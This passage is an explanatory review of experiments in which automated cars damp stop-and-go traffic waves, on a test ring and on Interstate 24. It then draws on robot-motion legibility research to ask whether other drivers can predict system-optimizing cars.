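| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 to 14.1 (−42.5%) | 21.8 to 17.0 (−22.1%) | 29.0 to 20.9 (−28.1%) |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 to 0.12 (−98.6%) | 9.50 to 2.27 (−76.2%) | 9.66 to 2.47 (−74.4%) |
| Throughput (cars per hour) | 1,827 to 2,085 (+14.1%) | 1,828 to 2,008 (+9.8%) | 1,755 to 1,711 (−2.5%) |

The fuel figures measure savings against traffic with a fully developed wave. Before the first wave in experiment A, the cars used 18.8 litres per 100 km, and the best controlled period used 25% less than that. In experiment C, the cars used 17.7 litres before the wave and 20.9 under control, so the controller eliminated only part of the extra fuel use caused by the wave. *Feedback control algorithms for the dissipation of traffic waves with autonomous vehicles* describes a field test with 22 human drivers and one automated car in which total fuel use fell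 by up to 20%.

There is strong evidence that one controlled car can reduce braking and fuel use on such a ring, but weaker evidence that it increases throughput and so gets people to their destination sooner. In experiment A, throughput was highest, at 2,133 cars per hour, after the researchers had switched the controller off. In experiment B, it was 1,908 after control ended, compared with 1,828 before control began, even though fuel use and braking had returned to their earlier levels. Something besides the controlled car was probably speeding up the traffic, perhaps drivers getting used to the track. Each experiment was also run only once.

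### What the drivers could not do

The experiments used only one lane, so they could not show whether, or how often, people would cut into the gap in front of the CAT Vehicle. Lane changes can trigger waves, but Stern and colleagues note that they can also damp them, because a car that moves over leaves a gap in its old lane. *A rigorous multi-population multi-lane hybrid traffic model and its mean-field limit* (2022) simulated a ring with several lanes. One automated car still reduced waves there, though the traffic depended heavily on how readily drivers changed lanes. The simulated drivers followed fixed rules, so they could not learn that one particular car leaves room. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports on a later 100-car test on a real four-lane highway.

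The researchers told the drivers to behave as if in rush hour and to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead", so that they would not smooth out the wave themselves and make it impossible to tell what the CAT Vehicle had contributed. This is good design for measuring the effect of one car, but it also fixed the behaviour that might change as people adapt. A driver who left a longer gap after noticing calmer traffic, or who lost patience and dropped back, would have been disobeying instructions. On an open road, people might copy the automated car, which would add to its effect, or they might follow it more closely because it rarely brakes, which could make them slower to react when it does. The instruction may also have produced stronger waves than the same people would create if left alone, as the cautious drivers on Tadaki's first day suggest.

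The researchers had told the drivers not to guess when the CAT Vehicle was under automatic control, and the traffic still became smoother. But nobody asked the drivers what they expected the car to do, so the experiments can't show how well people predict it or whether they would drive differently if they knew its purpose.

The driver directly behind the CAT Vehicle most needed to predict it. The CAT Vehicle drove half a car's width further out than the others, to leave room for an emergency manoeuvre, and the researchers told the driver behind to follow as if it were in the same lane. An ordinary driver would not have the extra room or the instruction.

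The controlled driving lasted less than six minutes in experiment A and just over three in each of the others, or about nine laps at most. This left the drivers little time to learn how the car behaved.

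## From the test ring to open roads

Drivers on the ring had to follow the same car throughout. On a highway, drivers change lanes, join and leave, and run into waves that began kilometres ahead. In November 2022, researchers from Vanderbilt University, the University of California, Berkeley, Temple University and Rutgers University–Camden tested wave-damping cars in those conditions. Their project, CIRCLES, put 100 automated cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, for a five-day test called the MegaVanderTest.

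*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s, all production cars that already had adaptive cruise control. The researchers' software controlled each car's speed while a person steered. Along 4.2 miles of the road, 276 cameras tracked every vehicle, so the researchers could also see what happened to drivers outside the test.

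### What share of the traffic was automated

This part of Interstate 24 carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. Even if each of the 100 cars had made ten trips a day, those trips would have been less than 1% of the daily traffic. But the cars drove at the same hours on the same stretch, which raised their share locally. Hayat and colleagues expected 1% to 3% of the surrounding traffic to be automated, or one automated car for every 30 to 100 human drivers. The project's final report to the US Department of Energy, *CIRCLES*, puts the local share at more than 2%, while a Vanderbilt University web page on the project, also titled *CIRCLES*, puts it at about 5%. The first two figures are consistent, so the actual share was probably closer to 2%, which is less than half the share on the ring.

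### Finding the right speed on an open road

In experiment C on the ring, the automated car found the right speed by averaging its speed over the last lap. A highway has no laps, and the right speed depends on traffic that the car has not reached yet. Lee and colleagues therefore split the job between two programs. The Speed Planner, on a central server, calculated a target speed for each part of the road and sent it to the cars over the mobile phone network. A second program in each car determined how the car used the target, given the traffic immediately ahead.

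The Speed Planner combined two sources of data. INRIX, a traffic-data company, supplied average speeds for stretches of about half a mile, but these were about three minutes old. A wave travelling backwards at 15 km/h covers 750 metres in that time, almost a whole stretch. The test cars reported their own speed and position every second, which helped the planner correct for the delay. The planner then smoothed the speeds along the road so that a car would begin to slow gently before it reached a jam.

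The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a last step, which dealt with bottlenecks. Hayat and colleagues explain that the automated cars were meant to hold traffic back before it joined the queue. This would spread the vehicles over a longer stretch and bring their density closer to the level at which the road carries the most traffic.

### How the researchers trained the cars

Ninety-seven of the 100 cars used a controller that also came from reinforcement learning. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, scaled up single-car algorithms to the highway test. The controller received the car's speed, the planner's target, the current cruise-control settings, and whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres ahead, but not the distance to that vehicle.

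The controller could change only the cruise control's speed setting and its following gap, which had three options of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. A small computer changed these settings by electronically simulating presses of the steering-wheel buttons. The manufacturer's cruise control still followed the car ahead and braked.

The controller practised in a simulator that replayed 60 real trips on Interstate 24, 8.8 hours of driving in all. A recorded car led, the automated car followed it, and simulated human drivers came behind. The researchers chose settings that made these drivers amplify disturbances, so waves were bound to grow in congestion unless the automated car damped them. At each step the controller earned a reward of

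1 − *c*₁*a*² − *c*₂(*v* − *v*ₚ)² − *c*₃*F* − *c*₄*G*.

Here *a* is the car's acceleration, *v* its speed and *v*ₚ the planner's target speed. *F* is the average fuel use of the simulated vehicles at that moment. *G* is 1 if the gap ahead is too short or too long and 0 otherwise, and the four *c* values set how much each penalty counts.

The fuel term makes this a system-optimizing agent because it counts other people's fuel, and the objective omits the passenger's travel time. Fuel use alone would be a poor objective, because a crawling car burns little fuel per second. The penalties for missing the planned speed and for leaving too long a gap discourage the car from holding everyone up.

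Lee and colleagues also kept the speed setting between 15 miles per hour below the car's recent speed and 5 above it, partly to keep its behaviour socially acceptable. INFORMS (2023), a professional society for operations research, describes the worry that a slow, steady car with a long gap ahead may anger other drivers or tempt them to cut in. The simulated drivers behind the car could not get angry or cut in, because they followed fixed rules in a single lane.

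Before the road test, the researchers compared 12 car controllers and two versions of the Speed Planner in simulated waves, bottlenecks and free-flowing traffic. They wanted a combination that saved fuel in waves, raised throughput at bottlenecks and did no harm in free-flowing traffic. The baseline was simulated traffic with only human drivers, so the comparisons explain why the team chose its controllers but don't measure how well they worked in Nashville.

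### What happened on the road

Hayat and colleagues give the most detailed measurement, for a single RAV4 with a different, hand-designed controller. It calculated three accelerations and always used the lowest. The first kept the car slow enough to stop safely if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as possible. The second moved the car towards its target speed. The third anticipated braking ahead and slowed the car as gently as safety allowed.

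On the morning of 16 November, the car was driving in the third of four lanes when it met a stop-and-go wave. For part of the wave, it held a steady speed while the vehicles ahead kept stopping and starting, and the drivers behind it drove steadily too. Eventually it caught up with the slowest traffic and had to slow down. The variance of speed, which measures how widely speeds are spread, was 19.6 m²/s² among vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead of the car and 9.4 m²/s² among those up to 400 metres behind it, or 52% lower. The standard deviation was 4.4 metres per second ahead and 3.1 behind.

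| Vehicles behind the automated car, up to | Speed variance compared with vehicles up to 1,400 m ahead |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% |
| 400 m | −52% |
| 600 m | −52% |
| 800 m | −41% |
| 1,000 m | −22% |
| 1,200 m | −11% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

Each row includes the vehicles in the rows above it, so speeds must have varied more among the vehicles furthest back than among those ahead of the automated car. The oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind that car.

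The highway test had no matching run with the controller off. The vehicles ahead are a reasonable comparison because the automated car could not affect them. In the leftmost lane, which had no automated car, the wave passed through the whole area. But waves can strengthen or weaken as they travel, and lanes differ. On the ring, Stern and colleagues switched the controller on and off and saw the wave disappear and return. The highway result rests on one wave, so it is weaker evidence that the car caused the change.

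*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) cites Jang and colleagues' results for the reinforcement-learned controllers. The controllers cut carbon dioxide emissions, and fuel use by the same percentage, by 35% in simulations based on recorded trips but by only 12% to 16% in the field data. The field figure also depends on a model, because fuel use was estimated from the vehicles' recorded motion. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a Berkeley article, reports energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars. The average saving across the whole highway could be much smaller.

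The project page *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* reports that traffic density fell by 8% overall and by 52% while congestion was forming at bottlenecks, but it gives no baseline for either figure. Density also falls when fewer people drive, so this is weak evidence that the planner worked. None of these results measures travel time.

### Why a straight road is harder

*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* reports that Cummins and colleagues showed in 2021 that a wave-damping strategy can perform differently on a ring and on a straight road. The earlier worked example, in which each human driver amplifies a disturbance by a factor of 1.05 and the automated car passes on 0.3 of it, helps to explain why. When a dip in speed of 2 metres per second reaches the automated car, the car passes on a dip of 0.6, which grows to about 1.7 after 21 human drivers.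 On the ring, the dip then reaches the automated car again, and it shrinks further with every lap.

On a straight road, the automated car never meets that dip again. The dip returns to its original size after passing through 25 human drivers. If 2% of cars are automated and evenly spaced, 49 human drivers separate one automated car from the next, and the dip would grow to more than 6 metres per second. New disturbances also keep arriving from the traffic ahead.

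This fits the fading effect in Nashville. If vehicles in the lane were about 25 metres apart, front bumper to front bumper, 600 metres would hold 24 of them. The close match is partly luck, because the amplification figures are illustrative.

The ring also gives the automated car feedback on its own driving, because the traffic behind it soon becomes the traffic ahead that it responds to. Molnár and colleagues point out that on a highway, a car that reacts only to vehicles ahead gets no such feedback. To restore it, they propose connected cars that respond to the vehicles behind them as well. They also expect that drivers would have less reason to overtake a car that takes their interests into account.

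According to Ji and colleagues, the ring also had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as real roads, and all its cars were moving below 30 miles per hour. A controller that removes those waves can therefore eliminate much more waste there than on most commutes.

### How much smoothing could save

Ji and colleagues estimated what a wave-smoothing car could save on a real highway. They used camera data from Interstate 24 for 40 weekday mornings between May and July 2024, long after the 100-car test. The data included the average speed in each lane for every 32 metres of road and every four seconds. The researchers simulated a new car entering the road every four seconds and moving at the recorded speeds, which produced more than 500,000 trips.

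For each trip, the researchers calculated a smoother alternative with the same start, finish and travel time. The smoother car could never get ahead of the original, because traffic would have been in the way, and it could never fall more than a set distance behind. Within those limits, the calculation kept the speed as close as possible to the trip's average and avoided abrupt acceleration. They then estimated emissions for both versions with MOVES, the US Environmental Protection Agency's model, which bases emission rates on speed and engine load.

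With the gap limited to 0.1 miles (160 metres), a passenger car emitted on average 9.8% to 14.1% less carbon dioxide, depending on the lane, and 29% to 36% less nitrogen oxides. A limit of only 32 metres still cut carbon dioxide by 6% to 11%, so most of that benefit does not require a huge gap. This matters because drivers in earlier field experiments moved into long gaps or followed too closely behind the car that left them. Trucks could cut carbon dioxide by about 26% to 32%, more than twice as much as cars.

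The daily average varied from about 2.5% to 17.5%. The worst day had a crash or other incident that closed several lanes. On trips with a very low average speed, smoothing saved almost nothing and sometimes increased emissions, since no reasonable gap is long enough to absorb a deep, lasting slowdown. These large differences between days make it hard to compare a five-day road test with other days.

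These figures estimate potential savings. The calculation used the whole trip in hindsight, while a real controller has to predict the traffic ahead. It also assumed that no other driver would move into the gap. But it counted only the smoothing car's own emissions, and the drivers behind might save fuel too. The 12% to 16% from the MegaVanderTest is similar, but it comes from a different emission model. The choice of model can matter a lot. For the ring experiment with FollowerStopper, Ji and colleagues list a 15% cut in carbon dioxide under MOVES, while the fuel loggers had recorded 42.5% less fuel.

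### Cruise control that serves its own driver

Most automated cars on the road have no wave-smoothing software. Lee and colleagues note that commercial systems focus mainly on safety and the driver's comfort. In 2019, George Gunter and colleagues published tests of seven 2018 models with adaptive cruise control, from two manufacturers. All seven were string unstable, meaning that a speed disturbance would grow as it passed down a line of such cars.

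Later tests had broadly similar results. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* cites studies from 2021 to 2025 in which commercial systems responded late, kept cautious gaps and amplified disturbances, which was more likely at low speeds. Waves also formed in the simulated line of cars on commercial cruise control that Zhou and colleagues compared with human drivers in Hefei.

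A driver may never notice the problem, because the ride is comfortable and the car is in no danger. But the disturbance is slightly larger when it reaches the car behind.

The 97 cars in Nashville used this kind of cruise control, which has two modes. It holds the set speed when no vehicle is close ahead, and otherwise adjusts the speed to keep the chosen gap. Amplification happens in the second mode. By choosing a lower set speed, the researchers' controller could keep a car in the first mode for longer, so the car held steady while the vehicle ahead pulled away and came back. The same equipment can pass waves on or damp them, depending on who chooses the settings and why.

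### Ordinary automated cars at low and high speed

In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli studied automated cars as they drive now, without cooperating with each other. They collected more than 10 million four-second recordings of one vehicle following another from Waymo, Lyft and other public datasets. For each recording, they adjusted a standard car-following formula until the simulated follower moved like the real one. They then used the resulting settings to simulate lines of traffic with different shares and orderings of automated cars.

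Automated followers kept longer time gaps than human drivers at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), but shorter ones at 20 and 30 metres per second. Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. A lane carries 1,800 cars an hour if one passes every 2 seconds, but only about 1,640 if one passes every 2.2 seconds. In the simulations, automated cars therefore reduced flow at low speed and increased it at higher speeds.

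| Speed | Flow with only automated cars, compared with only human drivers | Growth of a disturbance along 100 vehicles, in the worst mixes | Length of the disturbances that grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | Lower | Up to about 3.5 times | About 1 minute or more |
| 20 m/s | Higher | Up to about 1.4 times | About 10 minutes or more |
| 30 m/s | Higher | Less than 1.05 times | About 26 minutes or more |

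The third column gives the 95th percentile of the simulated lines, so one line in twenty was worse. The last column gives the time from one slowdown to the next. A test of a few minutes could miss such infrequent slowdowns, even at 20 metres per second.

On a simulated ring, more automated cars raised the maximum flow when the researchers used behaviour recorded at 20 or 30 metres per second. But once the ring became too full and speeds dropped, flow fell more sharply in mixes with many clustered automated cars, because automated cars leave longer gaps at low speeds. In heavy congestion, traffic with only automated cars had the lowest flow of all, so these cars add capacity mainly when the road already flows well.

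Very small effects produce the growth in the table, since a disturbance reaches 3.5 times its original size over 99 followers if each amplifies it by about 1.3%. Clustering increases the growth because more automated cars follow each other. Suppose half the vehicles are automated. If they mix at random, one vehicle in four is an automated car directly behind another. If the chance that an automated car has another directly behind it rises to 80%, the proportion becomes two in five. These pairs tend to amplify the same slow disturbances, so their effects multiply, while an order that alternates more between automated and human-driven cars partly interrupts the growth.

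Part of the clustering effect may come from how the researchers measured it. In clustered traffic, the number of automated cars varies more from one simulated 100-car line to the next. A 95th percentile reflects the extreme lines, including those that happen to contain many automated cars.

The evidence on slow disturbances is also indirect. The researchers fitted their formula to four-second recordings and used it to calculate responses over minutes. Further simulations agreed with the calculation, but they used the same formula, so they can't show that real cars respond this way. The researchers also acknowledge that part of the difference between speeds may be due to the type of road, since fast recordings of automated cars often come from highways and slow ones from city streets. The model also leaves out lane changes.

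### What the effect depends on

Automation's effect on traffic depends on what the cars are designed to optimize, their share of traffic, their speed and their order. Cars with similar cruise control amplified waves when they served only their own driver. At 2% of traffic, they rarely followed one another, so they probably damped one another's waves less than those of nearby human drivers. The automated cars in the trajectory study reduced flow at 10 metres per second and increased it at 20. Clustering automated cars makes a disturbance grow if their controllers amplify it and shrink faster if their controllers damp it.

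However, a system-optimizing objective does not guarantee a benefit. On the ring, FollowerStopper brought the wave back when its target speed was half a metre per second too high, and Ji and colleagues found almost nothing to gain on the slowest trips, even with perfect hindsight. Such an objective is not always necessary either. The mostly self-interested cars that Chen and colleagues simulated increased flow because they could follow one another closely. The result also depends on a car's information, its following distance and the state of the road.

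The tests of commercial cruise control are a more serious challenge, because nearly all of them find that it amplifies traffic waves. Studies that predict greater stability often assume cars that communicate or controllers designed to damp waves. Automation doesn't inevitably cause instability, since the MegaVanderTest used production cars and still found signs of smoothing. But a city has little reason to expect calmer traffic from more ordinary adaptive cruise control on its roads.

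Automation may also make traffic less stable by making cars behave alike. Human drivers differ, and Lyu and colleagues cite research from 2021 in which models that treated all drivers as identical overestimated instability. If thousands of cars run the same software, they may all amplify the same disturbances, and traffic would lose some of the protection that variety provides. The experiments here do not isolate that effect. A test would need to compare a line of cars from one manufacturer with a mixed line in which each car, on its own, amplifies disturbances about as much.

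## Predictable, legible and optimal behaviour

The driver close behind a car that damps traffic waves has to guess what it will do next. People who work beside robots constantly make the same kind of guess, so robotics researchers have studied it in detail. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) separated two easily confused properties in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

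Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together. A person who knows which bottle it is going for expects a straight reach, so a straight reach is predictable. But the first half of that reach looks much the same for either bottle, so it isn't very legible. If the hand swings out to the right first, someone who doesn't know the target can tell early that it is the right-hand bottle, though someone who already knew would find the swing odd.

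### How an observer infers a goal

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the full mathematical model. It assumes that people expect efficient movement. For each possible goal, the observer judges how much of a detour the movement so far would be on the way there. The extra cost of a goal *G* is

E(*G*) = cost so far + lowest cost from here to *G* − lowest cost from the start to *G*.

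The weight that the observer gives to each goal falls exponentially with its extra cost:

P(*G* | movement so far) = P(*G*) exp[−E(*G*)] / Σ P(*G*′) exp[−E(*G*′)].

Here P(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. The sum runs over all possible goals, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the real goal, *R*, over the whole movement, with early moments counting for more. If the movement lasts for a time *T*, the score is

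∫ P(*R* | movement up to *t*) (*T* − *t*) d*t* / ∫ (*T* − *t*) d*t*.

The predictability score is simpler. It is exp(−*C*), where *C* is the cost of the whole path, so the path with the lowest cost is the most predictable.

The cost can be any quantity that the observer expects the robot to minimize. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (Jain, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used path length, and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still does. This choice makes the model easy to work through by hand. Suppose a robot moves from (0, 0) to B at (1, 4), while an observer thinks it equally likely to be going to A at (−1, 4). The table compares the halfway point of the straight line to B with a point on a detour to the right.

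| | Straight line, at (0.5, 2) | Detour, at (1.2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance so far | 2.06 | 2.33 |
| Extra distance if the goal is B | 0 | 0.22 |
| Extra distance if the goal is A | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| Probability that the goal is B | 61% | 72% |
| Length of the whole path to B | 4.12 | 4.34 |

The detour is a slightly wasteful way to reach B but a very wasteful way to reach A, so the observer becomes more confident that B is the goal. It makes the path about 5% longer and, at a constant speed, raises the legibility score from 0.58 to 0.62.

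These percentages assume a particular level of attention from the observer. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, divide the costs by a number, λ, that is larger for a pedestrian who is texting or talking. With λ = 2 instead of 1, the two probabilities fall to 55% and 62%. As λ grows, both approach 50%, and the observer learns less and less from the movement.

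The model breaks down when the detour is extreme. A robot that goes to B by way of (5, 2) travels 2.4 times as far as it needs to, yet according to the formula, an observer who sees it reach (5, 2) is 86% sure it is going to B. A real person would more likely wonder whether the robot was broken or going somewhere else.

### How planners trade clarity against efficiency

Dragan and Srinivasa limit extreme detours with a planner that makes movement as legible as possible while keeping its inefficiency within a chosen maximum. Other planners use a weighted sum of the aims. Jain and colleagues' planner balances legibility against distance from the person, visibility, smoothness and closeness to the robot's default path. It can give up some legibility where clear movement would bring the arm too close to somebody.

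In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model to produce robot paths with adjustable legibility. They trained it on many different paths, each labelled from −1 (as ambiguous as possible) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (as legible as possible). An operator picks a value, and the model generates a matching path. The simulated robot still reached its target every time at the most legible setting, and measured legibility changed smoothly with the setting. But they measured legibility with a formula and no human observers, so the study can't show whether people would notice the difference between two settings.

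### What happened when people watched

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human arm. The videos showed either a straight reach towards a target or an exaggerated one. Some people imagined the reach they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. On a seven-point scale, the straight reach scored 0.8 higher than the exaggerated one. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, the exaggerated reach averaged 6.75 and the straight one 5.73. Both effects were real but small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation between answers.

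HERB was an exception, because people did not find its straight reach more predictable. The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, and got five different answers. One thought the large hand would have to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. The model depends on what the observer considers efficient, and people don't agree on that for an unfamiliar machine.

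Another experiment, with 320 participants, tested seven levels of exaggeration. Legibility rose with exaggeration at first, then levelled off. A further 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were less confident with the most exaggerated version than with a moderate one, and more likely to think that the robot was going for neither object.

Moderate exaggeration can still help a lot when the options look alike. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 people steer a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets on a screen while software guessed the target and helped. Halfway through, participants had to say which target the software had inferred. They were right 54% of the time with ordinary help, barely better than chance, but 96% of the time with legible help at a medium setting and 99% at a high one. However, they rated the collaboration no better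 at the high setting, and some found it too assertive. In a test with a real robot arm and 15 people, legible help reduced users' steering effort by 27% but made the task 12% slower.

These observers mostly wanted to know a destination, but people who share a space with a robot may need to know how it will pass them. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk up and down a hallway two metres wide while a robot came the other way. In one of five versions, the robot made its destination as clear as possible. In a hallway this means driving straight towards the far end, so the most legible path is also the most predictable one. Participants rated this version the least competent and walked most abruptly when they met it. They did better when the robot showed early which side it would pass on, especially if it adapted its choice to the person's movements. In a second study, also with 45 people,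 showing the passing side still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, though their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

The driver behind a wave-damping car is in a similar position. Knowing whether the car is about to brake is more useful to that driver than knowing that it is there to save fuel for people half a kilometre back.

### Why system-optimizing cars are easy to misread

These experiments used robots and moving dots, so applying the observer model to traffic is an inference. But the model suggests why system-optimizing agents might be unusually hard to predict. An observer needs some idea of what the agent is trying to save, and most drivers assume that a car is trying to save its own passenger's time. If a car gives up some of that time to help people far behind, its best action looks wasteful to other drivers. The same action often serves both objectives, for example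 on an empty road, but when the best actions differ, optimizing for the system can make the car less predictable.

Suppose a car slows near a motorway exit with open road ahead. The driver behind would normally assume a 10% chance that it is leaving and a 90% chance that it is staying on. Slowing carries no extra penalty for a leaving car but a penalty of 2 units for a staying car. The weights are therefore 0.1 for leaving and 0.9 × exp(−2), or about 0.12, for staying, so the driver now thinks there is a 45% chance that the car is leaving. The car is actually staying on and slowing to damp a traffic wave. A driver who expects the lane to clear may close up and then have to brake when it doesn't.

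If the driver knew that this car slows to damp waves, slowing would carry no extra penalty under either explanation, and the chance of leaving would stay at 10%. Without that knowledge, the chance of leaving rises to 86% for a very attentive driver (λ = 0.5) but only to 23% for a distracted one (λ = 2). The attentive driver is more badly misled because the mistake is in the list of explanations, and this driver draws firmer conclusions from it.

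The argument applies only where people nearby have to react to the agent. An automated car that takes Pigou's long road to relieve the short one makes its own trip longer to benefit the system, but the driver behind it sees nothing unusual. Misreading the car matters more when it changes speed, leaves a gap, or yields at a narrow stretch because of a queue the other driver can't see.

A wave-damping car that stays in its lane could exaggerate its motion to make its purpose clear, as the robot arm did, only by varying its speed. That may be enough to convey something. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) kept a robot's path the same and changed only the timing, and people still picked up on qualities such as how confident the robot seemed. But a car that slows earlier or more noticeably also opens a longer gap, which makes cut-ins more likely, and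 it would look even more like a car about to leave the motorway.

### Whether people can learn the pattern

Drivers can learn to predict a car from its habits without working out its purpose. They already know that buses stop often and that learner drivers hesitate. In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, people became significantly better at predicting a robot after watching it, but the size of the improvement depended on how natural the robot's movement was.

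Experience with an agent can also mislead people about when to step in. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put shapes in the right holes. They tended to withhold corrections from an arm that usually failed, even when it needed them, and to make unnecessary corrections to one that usually succeeded. The researchers had expected the reverse.

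What drivers can learn also depends on what they can see. The cars in the Nashville test slowed before they reached a jam. A driver behind one of them would often meet the jam a minute later and could connect it to the slowing. If a car slows for the benefit of people behind it, the follower repeatedly sees the slowing but never sees the reason for it.

A more optimistic reply is that steady driving may be easier to anticipate than human driving, whatever its purpose. In experiment A on the ring, hard braking almost vanished once the automated car held a suitable speed. The driver behind could have predicted that car fairly well by assuming it would keep doing what it was doing. This reply is stronger than the misreading argument because the follower needs only that assumption for most of the drive.

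The rare exceptions are the problem, such as the sharp drop in speed FollowerStopper commanded when the gap ahead became too short. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) cites several field and simulator experiments in which people followed automated cars more closely or accepted shorter gaps, often because they assumed the cars were predictable. Following closely leaves less time to recover when the car does something unexpected. Other drivers can also take advantage of a car that is too easy to predict.

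### Merging with an automated car

Scarì and colleagues tested how people experience an automated car when they don't know they have met one. Twenty drivers, in ten pairs, wore virtual-reality headsets and practised merging on a simulated highway, then merged 40 times each. The researchers told them that their partner was always driving the other car. In half of the trials, it was automated, with a controller that plans around how the human driver is likely to respond.

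The automated car did tolerably well by the usual measures. Drivers collided with it 11 times and with each other 3 times, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they spent significantly longer looking at the automated car, which the researchers take as a sign of extra mental work. They also reported feeling safe at the end of a merge less often with it than with a human driver.

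Each car had its own colour, and 13 of the 20 drivers noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. One complained that the green car, which was automated, "didn't know what he wanted to do". Others described abrupt changes of speed, or called the automated cars aggressive. The drivers thought they were dealing with a person, so a dislike of automation can't explain the complaints.

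This study is good evidence that a car can complete its manoeuvres and still be hard to read, but much weaker evidence about automated cars in general. It tested one controller, which the researchers had to adapt and retune for their simulator, and the headsets showed no rear-view mirrors, so drivers had to turn their heads to check on the other car. The controller also wasn't designed to serve the whole traffic stream, so the results don't show how much harder a system-optimizing objective would make a car to read.

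### What rear-end crashes can show

If drivers misread automated cars, some of them should run into the back of one. Crash reports from robotaxis could show this, but the share of crashes in which the robotaxi was struck from behind is a poor measure, because it also rises when the robotaxi has fewer crashes of other kinds. Suppose that human-driven cars have 40 crashes over some distance and are struck from behind in 10 of them. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet is also struck from behind 10 times but has only 6 other crashes, because it makes fewer mistakes of its own. The share is 25% for the human-driven cars and 63% for the driverless fleet, although the risk of being struck from behind is the same.

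The rate per mile is a better measure, but it has other explanations too. Taxis stop more often than private cars, and on busier streets, to pick up and drop off passengers. Crash records are more complete for driverless cars than for human drivers. Some drivers also hit the vehicle ahead because they are looking at a phone or following too closely.

A fair comparison of robotaxis and human-driven cars would use the same streets and the same threshold of damage. To isolate the effect of unpredictability, researchers would also need to know what happened in the seconds before each crash. A driver who hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light is unlikely to have crashed because its behaviour was hard to predict. Misreading is a much more plausible cause if the robotaxi braked where human drivers almost never do, although it might have braked so hard that even an attentive driver who expected it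 to brake could not have stopped.

### Several observers at once

Most research on legible movement assumes one observer who can see everything, but a car on a highway has observers on every side. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022), people watched parts of a robot's movement from different angles and guessed the robot's target. The viewing angle affected how legible the movement was.

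Movement that is clear to one person can mislead another. This could happen in the earlier example if a second observer couldn't see A but could see a third possible goal, C, at (3, 4).

| Probability that the goal is B | Straight line, at (0.5, 2) | Detour, at (1.2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Observer who sees A and B | 61% | 72% |
| Observer who sees B and C | 57% | 45% |

The detour to the right helps the first observer by ruling out A, but it makes the second observer think the robot is more likely to be going to C. Similarly, when a car slows early near a highway on-ramp, a merging driver can tell that it is making room, but a driver behind who can't see the ramp sees no reason for it to slow.

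Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, go further and plan for observers with opposed motives. Each observer sees only part of the area and is rated from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly). The planner tries to show friendly observers its goal and hide it from hostile ones, for example by staying out of a hostile observer's sight or heading for a decoy first. The same idea could apply to a wave-damping car. It has good reason to show the driver behind that it will hold its speed, but less reason to show drivers in the next lane that it will brake for anyone who cuts in.

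### Lights and other signals

A car can also communicate without changing how it moves. One proposal is an external light that comes on whenever software is driving. In the observer model, the light changes the probabilities other drivers start with, so it helps only if they know what marked cars tend to do.

In the motorway example, a general marker of automation may help little. When the driver behind had never heard of wave damping, slowing raised the chance that the car was leaving from 10% to 45%. Suppose the car now carries a light that marks automation, and the driver knows that one in ten of the marked cars that stay on the motorway damps waves, while the rest serve their own passengers. When the car slows, the chance that it is leaving is still 33%, compared with 10% if every marked car damped waves. A light that covers both ordinary cruise control and wave-damping software leaves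 most of the misreading in place because it doesn't show whether the car damps waves.

Some evidence on signals is encouraging, but most of it concerns pedestrians. Scarì and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study in which some displays on automated vehicles helped pedestrians understand what the vehicle would do, and another in which text was among the clearest formats. A pedestrian at a kerb has time to read a short message, but a driver following at motorway speed has less time and already watches the brake lights, which show what the car is doing now. A signal about what the car will do next, such as "holding this speed", would probably be more useful to that driver than one that says the car is automated. The hallway robot did better for the same reason when it showed which side it would pass on rather than its destination.

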